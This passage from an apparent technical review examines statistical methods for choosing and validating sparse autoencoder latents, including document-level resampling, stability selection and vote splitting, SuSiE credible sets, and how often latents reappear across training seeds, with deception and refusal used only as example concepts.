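Suppose each class has 100 documents of 100 tokens, and the difference between two latents' activations has a correlation of 0.2 between any two tokens in the same document. The variance of the average difference over these tokens is $1 + 99\times0.2 = 20.8$ times what it would be if the tokens were independent, so the 10,000 tokens in each class contain about as much information about that average as 480 independent ones.

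Resampling tokens misses this and makes the gap between the latents look about 4.6 times as precise as it is. When two latents are equally good, one of them wins at least 90% of resamples in about a fifth of datasets with document resampling, and in almost four fifths with token resampling. A researcher who resampled tokens would therefore usually conclude that an arbitrary choice was stable.

The solution is to sample whole documents and keep each document's tokens together. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for SAE latents that match concepts in images, similarly splits its data by image so that patches from one image never appear on both sides of the split. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,789 stretches of DNA from 1,362 larger regions and kept all stretches from the same region on one side.

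Studies that use only the activation at the last token already have one row per text, but their texts may not be independent. Researchers often generate many prompts from a few templates, or write an honest and a deceptive version of the same story. In these cases, the unit to resample is the template or the pair. With 1,000 prompts from ten templates, the number of independent examples may be closer to ten than to 1,000.

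### A latent that wins every time for the wrong reason

Resampling measures how much a choice depends on which texts were in the sample, so it can't detect a problem that affects all the texts. Suppose a team collects deceptive texts from role-play scenarios and honest ones from factual questions. On these texts, a latent for role-play has a mean difference of 1.3, and a latent for deception has a mean difference of 1.0. With 100 texts per class and a correlation of 0.9 between the two latents, the role-play latent's lead of 0.3 is nearly five standard deviations. It would be chosen in practically every new sample of the same kind, and in nearly all half-samples of this one.

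Collecting more such texts makes the wrong latent's lead even more certain. Random penalties don't help either when deception and role-play always occur together, since the label then marks role-play as much as deception. Separating the two requires different texts, such as honest role-play and deceptive answers to factual questions.

If the texts come from several sources, the researcher can leave out one source at a time and repeat the selection. A latent that is selected when all the sources are included but not when one is left out probably depends on something particular to that source. This test can't reveal a confound that all the sources share.

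SeqMaestro tests a variable's stability by checking whether it reappears in random subsamples. It also tests whether the variable by itself is related to the outcome and whether the model loses accuracy without it. A confounded latent could pass all three tests because they all use data with the same confound.

### No direct test on safety concepts so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied stability selection to SAE latents for deception, refusal or another safety concept. Researchers studying SAE stability have mostly examined whether latents reappear when the dictionary is retrained, as Gerasimov and colleagues do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how the reproducibility of latents depends on the amount of data used to train the SAE, not on the labelled examples used to choose a latent.

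*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It selects latents by how they respond to variants of a prompt, and uses the Jaccard index to compare the sets chosen by two selection rules. This measures how much the choice depends on the rule when the prompts stay the same. Liu and colleagues' steering experiment also varied the latents but not the texts used to rank them.

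Computing time probably doesn't explain this gap. The language model and the SAE need to process each text only once, and the researcher can store the results. To repeat a mean-difference ranking on 100 half-samples, the researcher then only has to compute new averages. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimated that when there are more variables than examples, fitting the lasso to 100 half-samples takes about 25 times as long as a single fit, or roughly three times as long as tenfold cross-validation.

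Existing studies could easily adopt this method. Wang and colleagues, for example, could repeat the first step of their search for the "toxic persona" latent on random halves of their 44 prompts and count how often it reached the top 1,000 of 2.1 million latents. With a threshold of 0.9, the complementary-pairs bound implies that at most about 0.6 latents with below-average selection probabilities would be expected to pass. The bound would not guard against a latent that rose consistently because of some peculiarity of the 44 prompts.

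## What should be reported when several latents are interchangeable?

Stability selection can accept a consistent proxy, but it can also reject the latents that match a concept best when the dictionary contains several near-copies of one latent. Suppose a researcher runs the lasso on 100 random half-samples of the labelled texts and keeps the first two latents to enter each time. Latents 1, 2 and 3 are near-copies of each other and strongly related to the concept. Latent 4 is unrelated to them and more weakly related to the concept.

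| | Half-samples in which the lasso keeps it |
|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 34 |
| Latent 2 | 33 |
| Latent 3 | 33 |
| At least one of latents 1 to 3 | 100 |
| Latent 4 | 90 |

With a threshold of 60%, the researcher would report only latent 4, even though the lasso selected one of the three near-copies every time, an effect statisticians call vote splitting.

Ranking by mean difference divides selections among near-copies only if it keeps fewer latents than there are near-copies. If it keeps 50 per half-sample, it will normally include all three. The lasso is more likely to divide selections, because once one near-copy is in the model, the others add almost nothing to the prediction.

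### Two proxies for one hidden cause

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof that the lasso behaves this way. Their model has a hidden cause $Z$ that nobody observes, two equally good proxies for it, and a third variable that researchers observe directly:

$$y = \beta_Z Z + X_3 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_1 = Z + \zeta_1, \qquad X_2 = Z + \zeta_2$$

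$Z$, $X_3$ and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed. $Z$ and $X_3$ have variance 1, and $\beta_Z$ is a little above 1, so the hidden cause $Z$ matters more than $X_3$. As the penalty falls from a very high value, variables enter the lasso one after another, in an order known as the lasso path. By the theorem, the probability that $X_1$ enters first, followed by $X_3$, tends to one half as the sample grows. By symmetry, the same is true of $X_2$ followed by $X_3$.

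The two proxies start out with the highest correlations with the outcome, and which one enters first is random. As its coefficient grows, the fit explains more of $Z$, so the second proxy's correlation with the residual falls almost as fast as the first proxy's. $X_3$ then has a higher correlation than the second proxy and enters next. If a researcher keeps the first two variables on each half-sample, the expected selection frequency tends to 1 for $X_3$ and to one half for each proxy, so the less important variable ranks first.

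The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The noise in the proxies has to shrink as the sample grows, and $\beta_Z$ has to lie in a band just above 1 that also narrows towards 1. If the hidden cause were much stronger, a second proxy could be worth more than $X_3$. Even with the most favourable constants, these conditions imply a sample of at least about 44,000, and twice that for the result about half-samples. At 44,000, the two proxies have a correlation of nearly 0.99. So the theorem proves that vote splitting can happen, but a researcher with 1,000 texts can't use it to work out how likely it is.

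The simulation in the same paper is closer to ordinary conditions. Faletto and Bien generated 200 observations of 100 variables. Ten were proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden cause of the outcome, ten were weaker signals, and 80 were noise. The hidden cause had a coefficient of 1.5, and the weaker signals had coefficients from 1 down to about 0.32. Any single proxy would have predicted the outcome better than any of the other 90 variables. Yet in the example they plot, the proxies had lower selection frequencies than many of the weaker signals. Over 1,000 repeats, stability selection predicted worse than the ordinary lasso at most model sizes, because it tended to leave out every proxy.

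Stability selection also had the highest stability score at most model sizes. It avoided the most random part of the problem, the choice among the ten proxies, by selecting none of them. A method can therefore score high on agreement between selected sets and still miss the strongest signal in the data.

### Counting groups instead of latents

Their remedy, cluster stability selection, starts with all the variables divided into groups. The researcher resamples as before but calculates, for each group, the share of half-samples in which the rule keeps at least one member. In the example with four latents, this share is 100% for the group of near-copies, so they rank above latent 4.

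To use the group in a regression, the researcher replaces its members with a weighted average of their activations. Faletto and Bien offer three ways to set the weights:

| Weighting | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to selection frequency | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Most frequently selected member only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last option gives a single latent, but here latent 1 gets all the weight because of one extra half-sample. Anyone who reports latent 1 should also report how close the other latents came.

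An average can be a better predictor than any member because the members' errors partly cancel. Suppose each proxy $j$ equals the hidden cause plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_j^2$. In a large sample, using the weighted average instead of the hidden cause itself raises the squared prediction error by

$$\frac{\beta_Z^2}{1+\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

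With $\beta_Z = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.25, one proxy adds 0.20 to the error, while the average of three such proxies adds only 0.08. Each additional proxy reduces the error further if the proxies are weighted correctly. Equal weights can increase the error when the proxies differ in quality. For example, if the noise variances are 0.05, 1 and 1, the least noisy proxy alone adds 0.048, the equally weighted average adds 0.186, and the optimally weighted average adds 0.043.

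Researchers don't know the noise variances, but if a rule selects cleaner proxies more often, the first option gives those proxies more weight. These frequency weights predicted best in a simulation with five strong proxies and ten weak ones. They also did best on real data about the flowering time of 1,058 plants, where the groups had to be estimated.

The formula assumes that the proxies' errors are independent, which is doubtful for latents. Three latents for deception may all be active on fiction, and averaging them won't remove that shared error. Even in the first simulation, the proxies shared some noise, so averaging all ten raises the correlation with the hidden cause from 0.90 to only 0.94. It would reach 0.99 if the noise were independent.

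Cluster stability selection keeps the error bound for complementary pairs, but applies it to groups: it limits the expected number of groups with low selection probabilities that pass the threshold. The bound holds for any division into groups, even one that makes no sense.

That generality has a drawback, because large groups are easy to select by chance. Suppose a rule keeps 50 latents at random from a dictionary of 16,384. It will select at least one member of a given group of three in about 0.9% of half-samples, and of a given group of 1,000 in about 96%. The large group doesn't count as an error under the bound, because its selection probability is high. A researcher who reports a group frequency should therefore compare it with the frequency that a random group of the same size would reach.

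### Either this latent or that one

Geneticists have a different approach to the same problem. In fine-mapping, they try to find which of many neighbouring DNA variants affects a trait. Almost all the methods use multiple regression, according to *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* (Li and Zhou, 2025). In *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, Spector and Janson (2022) analysed a British dataset in which over 40% of the variants had a correlation of at least 0.99 with a nearby one.

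The most relevant method for latents is SuSiE ("sum of single effects"). *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar et al., 2020) introduces it with an example of four variables, where 1 is identical to 2, and 3 is identical to 4. The outcome depends on variables 1 and 4. No method can identify those two from the data, but a good one should report that 1 or 2 matters and that 3 or 4 matters. The lasso selects one combination and leaves out the rest. The elastic net selects all four, which implies that they all matter. Stability selection with a strict threshold selects none.

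Bayesian methods can express the right conclusion. They start with a prior, a set of assumptions about which variables are likely to matter and by how much, and update it using the data. The usual output is an inclusion probability for each variable, the probability that its coefficient isn't zero. In this example all four probabilities are about 0.5, which is correct but doesn't show that the variables form two pairs.

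SuSiE also produces credible sets. A 95% credible set is a set of variables that, under the model, has at least a 95% probability of containing at least one variable with a non-zero coefficient. The aim is to find as many of these sets as the data support and to make each as small as possible.

The calculation is simplest when exactly one variable matters. For each latent $j$, the researcher fits a regression with that latent alone and computes its Bayes factor, $\mathrm{BF}_j$. This measures how much better the data fit a model in which the latent has an effect than a model with no effect at all. Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, give the inclusion probability as

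$$\alpha_j = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathrm{BF}_j}{\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{BF}_k}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the prior probability that latent $j$ is the one that matters. If the prior treats all latents alike, $\alpha_j$ is simply the latent's share of the total Bayes factor. To form the credible set, the researcher sorts the latents by $\alpha_j$ and adds them one by one until the total reaches 95%.

Suppose three latents have z-scores (coefficient divided by standard error) of 6.0, 5.9 and 5.8, far above those of the other latents in the dictionary. Gaps of this size would be typical if only the first latent mattered and the other two had correlations of about 0.98 and 0.97 with it. When the prior allows a wide range of effects, each latent's Bayes factor is roughly proportional to $e^{z^2/2}$. If the estimated coefficients stay the same as more texts are added, the z-scores grow with the square root of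 the number of texts.

| Number of texts | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | 95% credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 53.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Four times as many | 90.8% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 1 and 2 |
| Nine times as many | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1 |

In the original sample, the researcher can say with confidence that the concept is related to at least one of the three latents, but not which. Calling one of them "the deception latent" on a probability of 54% would overstate the evidence. The set shrinks as the evidence grows, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how finely the data can distinguish the candidates. If two latents were identical on every text, their probabilities would stay equal no matter how many texts there were.

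SuSiE allows for several relevant variables by adding up several of these single effects. It fits each one to the part of the outcome that the others leave unexplained and repeats the cycle until the results settle. Each effect then has its own credible set. The researcher has to choose the number of effects, but Wang and colleagues found that choosing too many did little harm. Surplus effects spread their probability thinly over many unrelated variables. Wang and colleagues discard the resulting credible sets with a purity filter, which removes any set containing a pair of variables with an absolute correlation below 0.5.

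The method was tested on real human genotypes with simulated outcomes. When only one variable mattered, 98% of the 95% credible sets contained it, and the median set had three variables. When five mattered, 90% of the sets contained at least one of them, but together the sets included only 37% of the variables that mattered. A latent's absence from every credible set is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

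One simulation in the SuSiE paper resembles the problem of the general scam latent. The variable with the strongest individual relation to the outcome had no effect, but was moderately correlated with two variables that did. Ranking the variables individually would have put it first. SuSiE also included it after one cycle, then dropped it as the fit shifted to the two variables with real effects. After ten cycles there were two credible sets, one with 3 variables and one with 37, and each contained a variable with a real effect.

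The scam example is harder because any two of its three latents reproduce the severity score perfectly. SuSiE treats its effects as independent given the data, so its output can't represent "two of these three". The credible sets might show one pair as the clear answer even though the texts fit all three pairs equally well.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The 95% in a credible set holds only if the model is right, and evidence from genetics suggests that it often isn't. *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* (Cui, Elzur et al., 2024) ran SuSiE for ten traits on a random 100,000 of 366,000 people, then compared the results with those for the full group. Of the variants with an inclusion probability above 0.9 in the smaller sample, 15% fell below 0.1 in the full one. If the model had been correct, about 1.8% of these variants would be expected to be false.

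Their simulations suggest that the main cause is a large number of small effects. SuSiE assumes that a few variables matter and the rest have no effect. When small effects accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution to a simulated trait, only about 80% of the variants with an inclusion probability of at least 0.9 affected the trait, compared with the 97% implied by the probabilities. A concept such as deception may well be spread over many latents in the same way, in which case SuSiE's probabilities would be too high for the few that stand out. Wang and colleagues also had trouble getting the method to converge on a good solution when 200 out of 1,000 variables mattered.

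Cui and colleagues' SuSiE-inf gives every variable a small effect in addition to the few large ones. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster implementation and another extension, SuSiE-ash. According to the Stephens Lab, when there are many small effects, SuSiE-ash's calibration falls between that of the original SuSiE and that of the more conservative SuSiE-inf.

Yes-or-no labels are another complication, since the original method uses linear regression. Wang and colleagues note that linear regression is often adequate for such labels in genetics, where effects are small, but a latent that closely tracks a concept has a large effect. Yang and colleagues extended SuSiE to data on the time until an event, such as the onset of a disease, and expect it to be easy to adapt to logistic regression. With any version, a researcher can repeat the check that exposed the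 problem in genetics by fitting the model to part of the labelled texts and counting how many high probabilities stay high when the rest are added.

### The grouping decides the answer

Cluster stability selection requires the researcher to group the latents in advance, and a different grouping can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the lasso chose three near-copies in 34, 33 and 33 half-samples, and we can suppose it never chose two of them together. If the researcher's correlation cut-off puts latents 1 and 2 in a group but leaves out latent 3, the pair has a selection frequency of 67%. It passes a threshold of 60% but fails one of 90%, while latent 3 fails both. If all three are in one group, the group's frequency is 100%, which passes both thresholds.

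Spector and Janson explain why no cut-off is right in general. A method that groups moderately correlated variables without using the outcome can't account for how well the outcome distinguishes them. With a strong effect and plenty of data, the variables may be distinguishable, so grouping them would lose detail, but with a weak effect they may not be, and should then be grouped. Spector and Janson's method takes the probabilities from any Bayesian analysis, including SuSiE, and searches for non-overlapping groups that are as small as the evidence allows. For example, it can give a group of three variables a third of the credit it would give a single variable.

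Arranging groups in a hierarchy, from broad to narrow, only partly solves the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that if the hierarchy joins variables 2 and 3 at its lowest level, the analysis can never conclude that "1 or 2" matters and has to report all three. In their simulations with five relevant variables, a hierarchical method produced groups with a median size of 54, compared with 7 for SuSiE.

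Keeping only the best member of a group is also risky. Dasgupta and Staerk (2026) warn in *Prescreen, Then Subsample* that a block of correlated variables may contain more than one signal, and that keeping a single variable can discard the other signals. A credible set has the same ambiguity, because it contains at least one relevant variable and possibly more.

Several measures can show which latents belong together. The most direct is the correlation of their activations on the labelled texts, because this correlation causes vote splitting in the regression. A related measure is co-activation, or how often two latents are active on the same input. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses co-activation to find families of latents, after adjusting for how common each latent is and dropping weak links. In these families, a general parent latent is active together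 with each of its more specific children, but the children are rarely active with each other.

Another option is the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which needs no texts. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) mapped the latents of an ordinary SAE for an image classifier so that latents with similar directions were close together. Families such as curve detectors had meaningful internal structure, but the boundaries between families were fuzzy. This suggests that a cut-off for cosine similarity would often be arbitrary, though the evidence comes from looking at a map of the latents for only one vision model.

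Researchers could also group latents by their effects, setting each one to zero and comparing how the model's output changes. This tests more directly what the model uses, but it requires many more model runs. It can also group largely unrelated latents, since a latent for violence and a latent for medical advice might both make a refusal more likely.

### Parts that are never active together

Grouping latents by correlation works for near-copies but fails for splitting and absorption, where several latents divide a concept between them. In the dictionary with separate latents for "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", no two of these latents are ever active together. If a tenth of all inputs are blue and the three shapes are equally common, the correlation between any two of the latents' activations is about −0.03. Grouping by high correlation would therefore put them in three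 different groups. Given enough data, SuSiE would return three credible sets with one latent each. This is accurate, but the output would not show that the three latents belong to one concept. If a single set did contain all three, the purity filter would discard it.

Latents that split a concept between them can produce the same selection frequencies as near-copies. If a researcher ranks latents by mean difference and keeps only the top one, three near-copies might be selected in 34, 33 and 33 of 100 half-samples, and so might three latents that each cover part of "blue". The researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking which texts activate each latent. Any one of the near-copies is enough on its own, whereas the three parts have to be used together. Their average is a perfect detector of blue, with the same value on every blue input and zero elsewhere.

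Absorption is harder to spot. Families based on co-activation depend on the general latent to link the specific ones, but with full absorption the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one is active, so the link disappears. Decoder directions may not reveal absorption either. In the first-letter study, the latent for "short" was only weakly aligned with the probe for words starting with S. The probe's direction therefore contributes only about 0.07 to the cosine similarity between that latent and the main S latent, far below any usual cut-off. Grouping latents by their effects is more likely to work, because setting either latent to zero lowers the score for the letter S, provided the researcher compares the change in output and doesn't require both effects to occur on the same words.

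A more practical method uses the labels. After finding the best latent for a concept, a researcher can set aside the positive texts on which it is active and repeat the search on the remaining positives. For words starting with S, the remaining texts would include those containing "short", and the latent that absorbed that word would rank high in the new search. Often few positives remain, so many latents will match them by chance, and the researcher needs to confirm each added latent on new texts.

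## Does the latent reappear when the dictionary is trained again?

Resampling the labelled texts tests the choice of a latent from one dictionary. Training that dictionary from a different seed would have produced different candidates, and the chosen latent might not have been among them. To measure this variation, several groups have trained many dictionaries on the same activations and looked for each latent's counterpart in the others.

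### Thirty per cent shared

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same texts in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of two dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

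Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Dictionaries a quarter of that size, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

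Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to describe. One activated on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary activated on punctuation and short connecting words. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

TopK SAEs shared fewer latents across training runs than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even when the same number of latents were active. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

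They also report that Google's researchers told them every dictionary in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. If someone compares those dictionaries instead of retraining, any agreement may partly reflect the shared seed.

### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's own. The latent's reappearance probability is this count divided by 95.

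On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but the rates form a large cluster near 100% and a small, separate one near 0%. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. Between 8 and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 40% or so lay in between. A researcher can learn a lot about one latent from two more training runs, because an unstable latent would reappear in both at most once in 400 times. The check is weaker for the latents in between, since one that reappears 65% of the time would still reappear in both runs about 42% of the time.

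To test whether unstable latents matter, the team set random groups of stable or unstable latents to zero, with four times as many latents in the unstable groups. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable groups had more total activity. Removing the unstable groups still had much less effect on the reconstruction, and on the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. These results are averages over large groups and ordinary text, so a single unstable latent could still be important on the few texts where it is active.

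Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions, and GPT-5 could tell them apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. These differences are mildly encouraging for anyone looking for deception or refusal, since neither is about spelling, but the study didn't test such concepts.

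Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents share some structure and aren't simply noise. The decoder directions of unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the subspace that contains them in one dictionary also fits the unstable latents of another. These latents may change between training runs because a plane has no unique pair of axes, so each run can describe the same plane with different directions. The team tested this on artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

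The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By the team's measure, the unstable directions fill roughly 450 to 500 of the activation's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable ones. Recovering the same subspace is therefore a much less specific result than recovering the same direction.

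As a control, the team trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still got high scores for their descriptions, so retraining revealed a failure that reading the top examples would have missed.

### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

Each number is the average chance that a latent in one dictionary has a match in another, but the two numbers come from different dictionaries and use different definitions of a match.

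| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Latents in each dictionary | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Requirement for a match | Same partner by encoder and by decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Average share matched | 30% | about 75% |

Pairing latents one-to-one, rather than letting several share a counterpart, made little difference when either team checked. Requiring the encoders to match as well as the decoders can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With a common training set-up, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but under 2% met the stricter rule that includes the encoders. It is unclear how much of the gap between 30% and 75% comes from the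 rule and how much from the model and the size of the dictionary.

The right rule for matching latents across training runs depends on the claim. Steering a model by adding a latent's decoder direction requires that direction to be reproducible. A decoder match isn't enough for using the latent as a detector, because the encoder determines when the latent is active.

### Sparsity, training data and width

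Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it had a decoder match in both of the other dictionaries. The stable share was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. At 256, 69% of the latents were never active, which accounts for part of the drop, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable. The activation has only 512 entries, so an SAE that can use 256 latents per token has many ways to reconstruct it.

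For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. The stable share fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. They also confirmed that designs with a sparsity penalty are more reproducible. An ordinary ReLU SAE with about 60 active latents had almost no unstable latents, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64.

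More training reduces instability but doesn't remove it. When the same team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK-type SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was 2.2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already about as good as the reference's. The fairest benchmark for the 29% would be a pair of dictionaries both trained on the full amount of data, since even those might not match completely. The amount of data also had little effect on how accurately the best single latent detected a labelled concept. Two dictionaries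 can therefore detect a concept equally well while sharing few latents.

The same experiment shows that a latent can have a partner without having reappeared. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the latents had the same partner whether they were matched by encoder or by decoder, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. One pair with medium similarity matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

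Dictionary size has no consistent effect on the share of latents that are unstable. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, that share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. When two dictionaries differ in size, a latent in one may have no one-to-one counterpart in the other. Leask and colleagues handled this by linking every pair of latents with similar decoder directions and swapping whole linked groups between dictionaries. A named latent may correspond to a group of latents in a larger dictionary, or to nothing in a smaller one.

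The usual cut-off of 0.7 also comes from their work. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, it roughly separated latents that added information to a smaller dictionary from those that repeated information already in it. They used 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether statistics from one run can predict which of its latents will reappear. For each latent, they measured how often it is active, how strongly it activates, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the length of its encoder direction, its encoder offset, and its crowding. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A logistic regression on all six statistics separated stable from unstable latents with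 an AUC of 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and activation frequency alone reached 0.610.

They had expected isolated latents to be the ones that every run has to find, but latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. A crowded region might simply offer more chances for an accidental match, so they compared activations. The median correlation across tokens between a stable latent and its best match in another dictionary was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So when a stable latent on this model has a decoder match, the two latents usually activate on the same tokens.

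The AUC is somewhat inflated because the team left out latents that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries. A regression fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as one fitted on those models. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.772 when the team rescaled the statistics and 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. A researcher with one downloaded dictionary could use this method to flag latents that may not reappear, though its reliability on large models is unknown.

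Lim and colleagues, Gerasimov's team, and Paulo and Belrose each used the same data in the same order for every run, so their results cover only the effect of the starting weights. A dictionary trained on other texts, or on the same texts in a different order, could differ more.

### What counts as the same latent

A decoder similarity of 0.7 is far higher than two random directions would have, but it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and each direction accounts for only 49% of the squared length of the other. Two latents could each match a third at exactly 0.7 and still be at right angles to each other. Latents counted as "the same" can therefore be only loosely similar, although many matches are much closer than the cut-off requires.

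Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare decoder similarity with a measure of whether two latents are active together. Let $h_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ in one dictionary on a random token, and $h_k$ that of latent $k$ in the other. Their activation similarity is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(h_j h_k)}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j)\,\mathrm{rms}(h_k)}$$

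Here rms (root mean square) is the square root of the average squared activation. The similarity is 1 if the two latents' activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active on the same token. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither kind of similarity implies the other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every model activation perfectly.

Suppose a model adds the same direction to its activations for English and French legal texts. Two dictionaries might each have one latent for the English texts and another for the French, all with that decoder direction. The English latent in one dictionary and the French latent in the other have a decoder similarity of 1 but are never active together. Now suppose the model instead always adds two perpendicular directions, in equal amounts, when it reads a legal text. If both dictionaries have a latent for each direction,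 the latent for the first direction in one dictionary and the latent for the second direction in the other have a decoder similarity of 0 but are active on exactly the same tokens.

Two latents can also have similar effects on the model's output. If the later layers responded linearly, the similarity of these effects would equal $\rho_{jk}$ times the cosine similarity of the decoder directions as transformed by those layers. Latents that are never active together would then have a similarity of 0, however close their directions are.

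Any cut-off also forces a yes-or-no answer on cases of partial overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then move the weights of one dictionary onto those of the other. Each unit moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$ adds $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ to the total they minimize. They also add a small penalty that spreads the weight out and makes the solution unique. One latent's weight can go to several counterparts. If one dictionary had a single latent for "blue" and the other had three equally strong latents for blue circles, squares and triangles, each of the three would ideally receive a third of its weight.

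In dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents were both most active on words such as "mom" and "dad", but they matched only partly. About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, where it made up only 55% of the total. The second latent was therefore about 1.8 times as large, and it overlapped partly with other latents.

The weights and similarities depend on which documents the researcher uses. The team computes intervals for them with a bootstrap that redraws whole documents, uses the same redrawn documents for every dictionary, and recomputes the entire plan each time. In one simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5% of the time. In another, where a few rare documents had a large influence, they contained it much less often. The intervals could therefore be unreliable for a concept like deception, which may be present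 in only a handful of the documents.

The bootstrap also holds the trained dictionaries fixed. When the team compared how much dictionaries disagreed on two topics, the standard error from the choice of seeds was about twice the standard error from the choice of documents, so an interval based on documents alone would have left out most of the uncertainty.

### Latents chosen for a concept

Most of this work covers every latent in a dictionary, but the latents that people name are a small and unusual selection. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of SAEs for Boltz-1, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They had reliable labels because biologists have labelled many properties of the positions in a protein. In each of 21 layers, they picked the latent with the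 highest F1 score for each concept, which gave 735 winners. They measured each winner's stability as its average decoder similarity to its partners in two other dictionaries.

Stability and F1 had a correlation of 0.51. On its own, this would suggest that a winner that matches its concept well is also likely to reappear. But most of the correlation came from differences between types of concept:

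| Type of concept | Mean F1 of winners | Share of winners found in both other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Which amino acid is at a position | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape, such as a helix | 0.67 | 16% |
| Biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

Within each type, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.19, so a latent that fits a biological function better than another does is only slightly more likely to survive retraining. Even for the easiest type, where labels are exact and F1 scores are high, 44% of the winners failed the strict test.

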